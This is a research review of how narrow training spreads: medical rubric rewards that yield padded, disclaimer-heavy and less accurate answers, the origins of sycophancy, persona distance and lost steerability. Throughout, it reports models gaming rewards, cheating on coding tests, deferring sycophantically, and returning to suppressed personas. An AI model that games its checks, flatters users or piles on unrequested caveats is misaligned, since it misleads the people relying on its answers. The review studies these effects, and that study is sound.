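Shared weights are a better explanation. A model with only two adjustable numbers illustrates why. The general number raises the log-odds of an exhaustive answer on every prompt, and the medical number raises them only on medical prompts. Both start at zero, where about 5% of all answers are exhaustive. Since every training prompt is medical, raising either number has the same effect on the reward, so ordinary training by small steps raises both equally. By the time 73% of medical answers are exhaustive, 27% of all other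 answers are too.

The KL penalty does nothing to prevent this because it is measured only on medical prompts. Adding condolence notes to the training set, with either a penalty for drifting from the base model or a reward for suitable length, would keep the general number low, so most of the change would come from the medical number.

The tiny model could also have reached 73% by raising the medical number alone, with the same reward, the same penalty and no change to its condolence notes. A model that can recognize a medical question therefore doesn't need to become exhaustive elsewhere, and the objective favors neither solution. The exhaustive style spread because training divided the change between two equally good ways of reaching 73%. Experiments are needed to show how a real network with billions of weights divides such a change, and whether general solutions are easier to learn than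 narrow ones.

OpenAI's goblin data fit this account fairly well. Mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. This would happen if training had mostly raised something like the general number, because adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies any small probability by about the same factor, whether it starts at 1% or 0.1%.

Lost steerability may have the same cause. The formula allows a model to respond quite differently to a bare request for a note and a request for two lines in the voice of an old friend. But if training never includes instructions like the second, a general increase in exhaustiveness will also affect answers to prompts that ask for brevity. Dierking and colleagues found that instructions had less effect as the KL penalty weakened.

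### A character behind the answers

Marks and colleagues make the bolder claim, in their persona selection model, that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. In a strict version of this idea, training is a Bayesian update that raises the probability of such characters.

An example with invented numbers shows how that could make the style spread. A model starts out 90% confident that the Assistant is a careful doctor, who gives exhaustive answers to 80% of medical questions and short answers to the rest. It gives the other 10% to a compulsive explainer, who is exhaustive 98% of the time on every subject. Each exhaustive example multiplies the odds of the explainer by 98/80, or 1.225. Twenty of them raise the explainer's probability from 10% to about 87%, so the model's condolence notes get longer too. If four of the twenty had been short,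 the probability would have fallen to about 0.03%. A rubric that never rewards a short answer removes the evidence for a character who knows when to be brief.

Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong, partly because trained models develop some internal representations that their base models lack. The looser claim has better support. They cite models that learned archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. This case is closer to register than the insecure-code case, because the models learned vocabulary. Marks and colleagues also point to a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, which suggests that training made an existing type of character more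 prominent.

On this view, developers should ask what sort of person would give an answer as well as whether the answer is good. An assistant that must keep its system prompt secret can claim not to know what the prompt contains or decline to share it. Both replies protect the secret, but Marks and colleagues expect that rewarding the false claim would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

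*Claude's Constitution* makes a similar argument about rules. Anthropic believes that training Claude in even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is. For example, a model that learned to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, might come to see itself as caring more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. Anthropic therefore generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules, and it tries to explain the rules it does want Claude to follow.

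The example clearly resembles GPT-5.2 Instant's unrequested comfort, but Anthropic describes a risk and reports no experiment. The same answers could also come from many different characters. Someone who always recommends professional help could be a kind but timid friend, and it is hard to predict which character a model will end up with.

A character that spreads also doesn't have to bring one tone with it. Anthropic expects Claude's tone to vary with the context and wants Claude to respect preferences that users never state, such as staying with the programming language they have been using. If training conveyed a character like that, the habit that spread would be fitting the answer to the occasion, and the model's range of registers might even grow.

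A model could also learn several characters and switch between them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that must answer knowledgeably about everything except the 2024 Olympics. It could play a character who lies about the Games, or switch only for that topic to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. A model trained to answer medical questions thoroughly could play an exhaustive doctor for those questions and an old friend when writing condolence notes. Marks and colleagues suspect that such a switching mechanism would be fairly simple and might fail on prompts very unlike those used in training.

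The persona account makes one distinctive prediction, that the same answer can teach different lessons depending on the request. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. If every medical prompt explicitly asked for an exhaustive answer, giving one would show only that the Assistant follows instructions, and exhaustiveness should spread less.

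But the tiny model also predicts some reduction. If it has a third number that acts only when the prompt contains a request for exhaustiveness, training divides the same change among three numbers instead of two, and the share of exhaustive answers to other prompts reaches 16% instead of 27%. A drop in spread after such a change to the prompts would therefore not be enough to show that the language model had learned about a character.

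## What happens when thoroughness, neutrality or critique is rewarded

When developers reward thoroughness, models become too thorough on the kind of question they are trained on. Several experiments show this, and some partly correct it, but hardly any test whether the effect extends to other subjects. Researchers have good tests for neutrality but have run no comparable training experiment. Anyone who wants a more critical model also has to account for a tendency to agree with users that appears before preference training begins.

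### Thoroughness

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and a judge model decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was:

(weight of wanted features present + weight of unwanted features absent) ÷ total weight

All weights are treated as positive, so the reward runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a rubric on chest pain gives 5 points for saying when to call an ambulance, 3 for naming three possible causes, and 2 for avoiding false statements. An answer that gives only the warning, and gives it correctly, earns 7 of the 10 points, or 0.7. A longer answer that gives the warning and names three causes but gets a fact wrong earns 0.8.

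The real rubrics gave much more weight to content. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for what an answer must contain, against 8.6% for avoiding errors or other unwanted material. Nearly half the weight was for specific statements, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy, and 8.4% was for safety disclaimers. This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts a good answer includes but not all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated.

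When a strong judge provided the rewards, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Disclaimers increased more than any other kind of content. The model met 25.6% of the disclaimer criteria before training and 60.4% afterwards.

A panel of three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with the original's. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Its overall score fell by 1.02 points.

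The judges without rubrics still had instructions that favored brevity. They had to score conciseness and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions probably widened the gap between the two verdicts, but they don't explain the loss of accuracy. A user with chest pain would presumably want the judges to penalize errors.

A weak judge makes the problem worse. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under the stronger judge. By the end of that run, the whole panel rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. With the stronger judge, this figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Better judging therefore reduces the excess, but if the rubric is lopsided, even a judge that applies it correctly will reward answers that are lopsided in the same way.

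Mahmoud and colleagues are cautious about the cause. During training, answers to the same prompt tended to get longer as they met more of the content criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had no such link with meeting the criteria about what to avoid. However, they trained each configuration only once and didn't run a comparison with balanced rubrics.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is a more direct test because it changes how the points add up but not how the criteria are worded. It trains Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and measures their coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, which uses criteria specific to each case. Appropriateness is whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, judged by separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training. Ordinary rubric training raised the smaller model's coverage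 from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

The study attributes this to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by collecting easier points. It tested this incentive before training by editing the model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a medical item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, so a model gains by replacing that advice with one more technical term. Recommending a risky, unnecessary test did not lower the reward.

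### Repairing the rubric

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. For an emergency, the groups might cover ruling out dangers, deciding on tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points, for example if the answer delays urgent care.

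Suppose a group contains a hard criterion that the model meets 10% of the time and an easy one that it meets 50% of the time, independently of each other. With a weighted sum and equal weights, learning to meet the easy criterion every time raises the expected reward by 0.25. If the model must meet both criteria to earn any reward, the same improvement raises it by only 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.10. Improving on the hard criterion from 10% to 60% adds 0.25 under either scheme. Grouping therefore greatly reduces the incentive to meet the easy criterion without reducing the incentive to get the decision right.

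Training on the regrouped rubrics gave an appropriateness of 36.8 and a coverage of 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them or adding failure clauses still raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of what ordinary rubric training had lost. This supports the claim that the weighted sum causes some of the harm. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did about as well (36.7).

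None of these repairs brought appropriateness close to the untrained model's 54.1. Answers under the regrouped rubrics still averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, because points add up across groups. The untrained model scored high on appropriateness partly because its answers were conservative and left out much of what the rubrics required, so a developer might reasonably accept a somewhat lower score.

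More obvious fixes failed. Halving the length limit shortened answers by 42% but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length was more a symptom than the cause. Changing the weights didn't help either. Raising the KL penalty restored appropriateness only at levels that stopped the model from learning. But supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same data collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, which suggests the problem came from turning the checklist into a reward, not from the medical data.

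The damage from rubric rewards also depends on the task. The study trained separate models for medicine, science, general dialogue and writing. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, where judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. The authors don't know why writing differs, though they suggest that the writing models may work extra material into the text, while the medical models add it at the end.

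In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine another weakness, that the rubric never changes during training. Many criteria are generic and recur across prompts, such as the requirement that an answer be well organized. A model can satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. This is perhaps the most direct way a rubric produces a single register, since the same habit is rewarded on every prompt.

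Their remedy removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so the scores remain comparable. If half the criteria are removed each time, an answer that scores higher than the others only because of its bulleted summary has no advantage in half the steps, while one that is better on ten criteria keeps an advantage in nearly all of them. Both leads shrink by the same fraction on average, but the signal for the summary is much noisier and so should be harder to learn from. The team offers this explanation only as an intuition.

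They tracked quality with a stronger judge whose scores did not affect the rewards. In science, their largest model's score from that judge peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points by step 600, even though the training judge's scores kept improving. Late in ordinary training, answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. When half the criteria were removed at each step, the score fell by 16.4 points.

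The benefit in medicine was smaller. The largest model's average late score rose from 28.2 to 30.1, but removing half the criteria did not improve the smallest model's score. With 60% removed, the largest model did slightly worse than with no dropout. Dropout only slows the decline, but it needs no new criteria or extra calls to the judge.

Rewarding a model for meeting a rubric doesn't always make its answers longer. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model on 321 prompts that test whether it follows complicated instructions, with about seven expert-written criteria per prompt. On 81 other prompts, its average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the length of its answers fell 33%, from 1,097 tokens (pieces of words) to 733.

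This result is weaker than it looks, because Rao and Callison-Burch selected the best of ten saved versions using the same 81 prompts on which they report the drop, and answer length showed no trend over the 50 training steps. The model also stayed very close to its starting point (KL divergence below 0.003), so it may not have trained long enough to develop bad habits. Still, no trend in length is very different from a tripling. One likely reason for the difference is that padding can easily break an instruction, whereas a medical rubric that lists facts does little to discourage long answers.

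### Does thoroughness leave the clinic?

These experiments show that models overdo the rewarded behavior on the task they were trained on. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest to testing whether the excess spreads when they gave their medical model prompts from HealthBench, which it had not seen in training. Its answers there grew to 1.7 times their original length, so the habit carried over to new medical questions in a milder form. The regrouping study used a separate model for each field, so it did not test how medical training affects writing.

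None of the teams asked a medically trained model for a condolence note. Anyone with the saved models could run this test with only a few hundred everyday requests, counting the unrequested disclaimers and lists in the replies. The regrouped rubrics and dropout might reduce spread, because they reduce the excess that could spread. But they might have no effect on it, since neither one trains the model to treat a condolence note differently from a medical question.

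### Neutrality

Anthropic's test with paired political prompts, published in November 2025, scores acknowledgment of the other side, refusals, and even-handedness, meaning whether the two answers match in depth, quality and willingness to engage. The tasks include stories and jokes as well as essays, so the test covers several registers, but every task concerns politics.

Even-handedness and hedging are fairly separate. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94% for even-handedness, yet Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46% of cases and Sonnet in only 28%. A model can write equally forceful essays for opposing sides without hedging in either. A developer who rewarded the comparison between the two answers would therefore not have to reward hedging as well, though a judge that sees only one answer at a time has little besides hedging by which to assess even-handedness.

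OpenAI's political bias evaluation, published in October 2025, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wordings that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judge model scores each answer on its own for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's charged language, presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering only one side of a question that has several, and refusing, without good reason, to engage.

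The five faults don't include excessive hedging, so an answer that qualified every sentence could get a clean score if it covered the main positions and didn't refuse. Like the medical rubrics, this test checks for missing perspectives more readily than for surplus ones. That would matter mainly if a developer used its scores as a reward. Excess in political answers is a reasonable worry, but neither company's published results confirm it.

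No published test appears to examine whether training for political neutrality changes non-political answers. Neither company reports one, and both evaluations cover only political topics.

The two-copy experiment suggested for the condolence note would work here too. The copies would differ only in whether neutrality was rewarded, and both would be asked for a film review, a letter of recommendation and advice on which of two laptops to buy. If the copy trained for neutrality praised the candidate less firmly or wouldn't choose a laptop, neutrality would have spread to these tasks. The persona account is compatible with either result, since a fair-minded person can still say which laptop is better.

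### Criticism that becomes stubbornness

Developers want a model to disagree with users who are wrong and to listen to users who are right. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training for disagreement makes models ignore good advice. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered a question incorrectly, a simulated user supplied the correct answer, adding "I am not sure", and the researchers counted how often the model accepted it.

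Models given supervised fine-tuning on examples of disagreeing with false claims accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these valid corrections, depending on the model. Those models learned by imitation, so the figures don't show what a reward for criticism would do. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and rewarded for correct final answers accepted 35.9% to 50.2%.

There is no figure for the untrained models answering normally, so the nearest comparison is the same models prompted to think step by step, which accepted 60.9% to 75.2%. That prompt may inflate acceptance, since Beigi and colleagues found that models reasoning step by step tend to rationalize whatever the user has said. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but rejecting more than half of all correct suggestions is a poor result for an assistant.

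The training situations help explain this, because the user is wrong in both kinds. Either the model has answered correctly and the user objects, or the user's question contains a false claim. A model that always ignores the user can therefore get as much reward as one that weighs what the user says.

But a model can learn to resist pressure without becoming stubborn. Beigi and colleagues also trained models with an extra reward for each reasoning step that reduced uncertainty about the correct answer. These models accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of valid corrections. When a question contained a false claim, they answered correctly 42.6% to 50.3% of the time, compared with 28.0% to 37.0% for GRPO. Adding cases in which the user is right would be simpler and seems worth trying first.

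In the study, resistance to one kind of pressure carried over only partly to another. Training Llama 2 with GRPO on users' objections to correct answers raised its accuracy on questions containing a false claim from 6.8% to 14.2%, compared with 28.0% in the main experiment, so roughly a third of the benefit carried over. Even the wording of the objection mattered, with accuracy falling from 36.6% under the usual challenge to 16.7% under a slightly different one. What the model learned from GRPO was apparently quite narrow. This suggests that a few examples won't cure sycophancy, but it also slightly eases the concern that the effects of such training will spread.

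After applying their own training method, Beigi and colleagues tested code, mathematics and general knowledge and found only minor losses. They didn't test tone, so it is still unknown whether a model trained to resist false claims also becomes harsher about a user's first poem.

### Sycophancy before the reward

OpenAI partly attributed GPT-4o's flattery to a reward based on users' ratings. Many researchers similarly attribute sycophancy in general to people's liking for agreement, which reward models learn and then reinforce in the assistant. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released a saved copy after each stage of training. Three separate tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' stated opinions,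 and protected users' self-image when giving personal advice.

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, and the average increase in those four was 4.2 percentage points.

The 92% figure doesn't show that SFT taught the habit, because the base models already scored between 59% and 78% on the pressure test. All three models scored lower after SFT than their base models had, although SmolLM3 had dropped to 24.5% in an intermediate stage before SFT raised it to 53.4%. The personal advice results are more persuasive, because scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of SFT, and preference training then changed them by no more than 4 points.

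These results are strong evidence that preference rewards aren't the only source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. Rewards may still contribute, though. Many of the SFT examples were written by models that had themselves gone through preference training, so a habit that began with a reward could have spread by imitation, as some of the goblins may have done. And in one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by a further 11.7 points during the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That was more than it rose during SFT in the same test, and nobody has shown which of the rewards caused it.

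Researchers disagree partly because they use the word "sycophancy" for two behaviors. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates them using multiple-choice questions and 13 saved models from five lineages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and base models gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was mostly absent from base models but appeared in every post-trained model, including those that had been through only SFT.

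Their method also shows why counting changed answers can mislead. They measured, in log-odds, how strongly a model preferred its own answer to the user's suggestion and how far the suggestion shifted that preference. A suggestion that lowers the preference by 2 changes the answer if the preference started at 1, but not if it started at 3. Post-training multiplied the typical starting preference by about two to twenty, so a trained model could change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

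Yao and colleagues point out that a larger lead protects wrong answers as well as right ones. Some of the stubbornness that Beigi and colleagues measured could therefore come from greater firmness rather than from anything the model learned about disagreeing with people. Measuring the leads before and after training would help separate these two causes.

The best evidence that preference training can still matter comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They challenged models on 1,000 factual questions that the models had answered correctly. OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points from SFT to DPO on the same model. Their test used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model had already scored 60.5% before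 DPO, which may have left less room for an increase.

In half of the DPO data, a large model wrote all the preferred answers and a much smaller model wrote all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. But the data contained no open sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. The model didn't abandon a right answer in any of those 11.

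Blank and colleagues then swapped the labels on that half of the data. The sycophancy rate was 35% when the large model's answers were labeled as preferred and 0.6% when the small model's were. Since the prompts and answers were the same in both runs, the choice of which to prefer must have caused the difference. This is a clear case of spread, because training on ordinary answers changed how the model behaved in arguments that the training data didn't contain. It also shows that preference training can remove sycophancy as well as add it. The rate fell slightly at the DPO stage of Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a mixed pool of models, but it more than doubled when the researchers replaced those answers with the large and small models' answers.

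Such a trait is hard to remove by cleaning the data. Blank and colleagues used a method that had worked for other behaviors to find the examples most responsible for sycophancy, but removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect. Mentions of goblins are easier to find than sycophancy because OpenAI could search its training data for the word.

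## Experiments that change the prompt

Blank and colleagues could not remove sycophancy by deleting the examples that seemed to cause it. A developer with the same problem might try to confine a habit to one system prompt, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy personality, or tell the model to drop it where it is unwanted. Experiments that vary the prompt suggest that some prompts confine a habit far better than others. They also suggest that an instruction usually weakens a trained habit without removing it, and that heavy one-sided training can make the instruction nearly useless.

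### The same answers under fifteen prompts

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to show four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about mathematics, agreeing with a user's arithmetic, and cheating on coding tests. For each behavior, they trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 models. The example answers for a behavior were the same under every prompt. One prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", others described a journalist, a merchant, an angel or a homunculus, and one was random text.

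The models learned by imitating examples, without a reward. For the goblin habit, the team told a model to include a goblin in its answers to ordinary requests, then collected the answers. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, the model quoted goblin wisdom about the sun and stars. In the arithmetic examples, the user's answer was always right and the model praised it. In the test, the user's answers were wrong, and the team counted how often the model confirmed them. Code counted as cheating if it passed the tests shown in the request but failed the hidden ones.

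The team measured how far a behavior spread by its narrowness, which is its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A higher narrowness means less spread. After Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. With three training prompts that were more distinctive, the rates averaged 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others.

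Zhao and colleagues propose the persona hierarchy model to explain the difference. On this view, the default persona influences a language model's behavior in every context, and a system prompt adds a local persona on top of it. If the training prompt evokes something close to the default persona, training changes a part of the model that every context shares, and the habit spreads. If the prompt evokes a distant persona, training can change the local part without changing the rest. This adds to the earlier two-number model the claim that the persona's distance from the default determines how training divides a change between the general number and the local one.

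This gives a prediction that researchers can check before any fine-tuning. For each prompt, the team ran 10,000 web texts through the untrained model and averaged its internal activations at the last token of the input. They called this average the prompt's persona vector and compared it with the vector for the default prompt, which has no added system message:

persona distance = average over the middle layers of (1 − cosine of the angle between the two vectors)

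The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a distance of 0 means the prompt doesn't change the direction of the average activation. The distances are small in absolute terms. For a shortened version of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the distance was 0.0221.

Greater distance went with narrower spread. Averaged over the four behaviors, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract has "similarity" where its results show distance.) Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation between prompts in Qwen and a third in Llama. Correlations based only on the prompts' rank order were 0.60 and 0.47. The team advises using distance to rank prompts, not to forecast how far a given habit will spread, because the correlation varied in strength between behaviors.

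The word "persona" is also stronger than the measurement supports. The vector is the average change a prompt makes in how a model processes web text. That change may reflect a character, a subject, or just odd wording. For example, a prompt about a homunculus describes a distant persona, but it is also a very unusual piece of text.

### Where the habit sits

Zhao and colleagues next used activation patching to look for the behavior inside the model. In a chat model's input, the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn come before the request. A short marker, the same in every context, comes after it and opens the assistant's turn. The researchers ran a trained model and, at one layer, replaced its activations at one of these positions with those of the untrained model. If the behavior became rarer, the replaced activations had contributed to it.

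Where the goblin habit was narrow, overwriting the system prompt's positions removed much of it, while overwriting the assistant's marker did little. The pattern was reversed in the copy trained as a helpful assistant. In most models, cheating depended more on the assistant's marker than on the system prompt, but the system prompt mattered more in the narrower ones. Overwriting had much effect only in the middle layers. In one model that cheated broadly, overwriting the marker at layer 16 cut the cheating rate from 72% to 46%.

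This fits the idea that a general habit depends on something all contexts share. But it supports the persona account only modestly, because any habit that depends on a prompt must draw on information from the prompt's tokens. A simple association between the word "homunculus" and goblins would probably produce a similar pattern.

### Moving a prompt closer to the default

Zhao and colleagues tried to change the distance, because a correlation across 15 prompts can't show that distance controls spread. In the first attempt, they trained a model on a behavior under the default prompt, then trained it again under one of three other prompts. The table gives the results when both stages taught the same behavior. The first percentage in each cell is the rate under the second-stage prompt, and the second is the average rate under other prompts.

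| Behavior | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 40.2 / 46.4 | 63.8 / 0.4 | 72.8 / 68.0 |
| Agreeing with wrong arithmetic | 60.5 / 52.3 | 67.1 / 46.1 | 77.5 / 70.8 |
| Cheating on tests | 74.2 / 64.5 | 78.0 / 27.0 | 76.8 / 71.0 |

Goblin narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, and cheating narrowness fell from 51.0 to 5.8. Much of this is unsurprising, since the first stage had already put goblins into 46.4% of answers under other prompts. The second stage's effect is more informative, because on its own it left goblins in 0.4% of answers under other prompts, but after the first stage it raised that rate from 46.4% to 68.0%.

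Even that increase has a simpler explanation. Going from 46.4% to 68.0% is a rise of about 0.9 in log-odds. The same rise would take a habit from 0.16% to 0.4%, a change too small to notice. So without the first stage, the second stage may have raised the log-odds in other contexts just as much, but the low starting rate hid the effect.

Using pairs of different behaviors avoids most of this problem. After goblin training under the default prompt, narrowness for the arithmetic habit fell from 20.7 to 7.4, although the effect varied a lot between pairs. The goblin training also moved the later prompts' persona vectors closer to the default. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a prompt that confines a habit in a fresh model may confine it less well in a model with a longer training history.

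The second attempt changed the distance directly. The team trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under the shortened Nerdy prompt exactly as it would with no system prompt, which reduced the distance by 94%, from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then trained the target behaviors under the same prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1 for cheating and from 26.0 to 5.6 for the arithmetic habit. It also fell in every other combination of prompt and behavior they tried, nine in all.

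This is the best evidence for the model, because the first stage taught none of the behaviors that later spread. But the controls show how noisy the measure is. When the team aligned two unrelated personas with each other, the Nerdy prompt's distance hardly changed, yet narrowness fell by 9.1 points for the arithmetic habit and rose by 7.5 points for cheating. The main effects on those two behaviors are at least twice as large, at about 20 points each.

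The narrowness of goblin mentions fell least, from 61.9 to 51.3, even though the prompt had become almost indistinguishable from the default by the team's measure. Some cue evidently still affected when the model mentioned them. Of the three behaviors in this test, mentioning goblins is the closest to a habit of style. Persona distance may matter less for such habits than for cheating or agreement, but one word is too little evidence to settle that.

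### Resemblance in larger models

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reached a compatible result with a much larger model and a different method. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, on 8,000 short stories about people. Half of the stories included a helpful character who started talking about bees when told not to do something. The other half included a dismissive character who talked about crows instead. The researchers also ran the experiment with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

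They then chatted with the model about everyday matters and at some point told it not to do something. The model showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became the more common one. The model had therefore learned both quirks, and the prompt influenced which one appeared. The model also tended to show the quirk of the character more similar to the assistant when the quirks were registers, with one kind of character speaking like a pirate and the other in Shakespearean English.

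A developer who tested only the default persona would have seen the second quirk only occasionally, and might have concluded that training had barely taught it. Reading the prompts might not have helped, because it can be hard to guess which resemblance matters. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the helpers differed only in the university named on objects such as a cup or a sweatshirt. GPT-4.1 showed the quirk of the helpers linked to elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' quirk in 21.7%.

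In two studies of behaviors that training had suppressed except under one prompt, the wording of other prompts was a poor predictor of whether the behavior would return. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a hidden persona came back under prompts resembling the original and also under one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought a suppressed behavior back more strongly when they produced internal activations closer to those of the training prompt, and that this similarity predicted the effect better than comparisons of the text did. Both results are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the model's representation of a prompt matters more than what a person would take the prompt to mean.

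All of this evidence comes from explicit prompts, and Zhao and colleagues define context as a fixed system prompt. Someone who asks for a condolence note usually supplies no system prompt, so the context is in the request itself. Context could also build up over several turns or come from a document. It is unknown whether persona distance predicts spread between contexts of these kinds. Zhao and colleagues' 120 models also all come from two small models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters.

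### Forbidding a habit

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests lowered the rate to 26.2%, while the untrained model never accepted any. When the untrained model was told to accept everything, it still refused about a quarter of the harmful requests. In both cases the instruction had a large effect but did not fully override the model's default behavior.

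Another of their experiments used rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flaw in the grading, which let the model supply its own test and pass automatically. Under the training prompt, 49.8% of its answers came to exploit the flaw. Under a prompt that told it to solve problems normally and avoid reward hacking, 53.6% did. Results varied by about 8 points between runs, so the ban had no detectable effect. The untrained model never cheated under any of these prompts. (A penalty for departing from the original default persona almost eliminated the cheating.)

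A model this small may not have recognized that supplying its own test counted as reward hacking. If so, the prompt failed because its wording was too general for the model to apply, and describing the exact trick might have worked better. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a loss of steerability.

### Training one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues studied steerability more closely, using questions where either answer is reasonable. Their 2,953 questions came from CDEval, a test based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and the answers reflect different attitudes to uncertainty. The team trained twelve copies of each model, one toward each end of each dimension. They used SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, then repeated the training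 with RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

The team held back 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family. In the default test, the model received a question with no viewpoint attached. In the steering test, the prompt described one end of the dimension as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception, even against its own preference. A question counted as steerable only if the model's answer matched the prompted principle for both ends. The team showed the two options in both orders and averaged the results, so a preference for the first option could not decide the outcome.

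During SFT, Llama's default answers moved to the trained side on nearly all questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, and on 100% of them by the end. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. Steerability fell more slowly, from 88% at the start to 27% after 48 updates and 0.9% at the end. The results for work and family were almost the same, with 99% of defaults on the trained side and steerability at about 1%, although the model had trained on no questions from either subject.

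The DPO runs show that a model can have a fixed default and still follow instructions. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but the model remained steerable on more than 80% of questions with the strongest penalty for leaving the base model (β = 0.5) and on fewer than 25% with the weakest (β = 20). A test of default answers would have found almost no difference between these two models, even though a user who disagreed with the default could usually have steered only the first.

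The RLHF runs tested what happens when the people supplying preferences disagree. At the highest pressure, a reward model trained on unanimous labels moved 92% of default answers to the trained side. The figure was 93% when labels were split 75 to 25, and 70% when they were split 55 to 45. The formula for preference training predicts this amplification of majorities. The reward model also contributed to it, because after learning from labels that favored one side three times out of four, it scored that side higher on nearly every question.

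### Answers in the model's own words

Multiple-choice results can exaggerate what a model has lost, because a model trained to pick options may learn a habit that applies only to picking options. Dierking and colleagues therefore removed the options and asked for a few sentences on each question. A judge model rated the position each answer took from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

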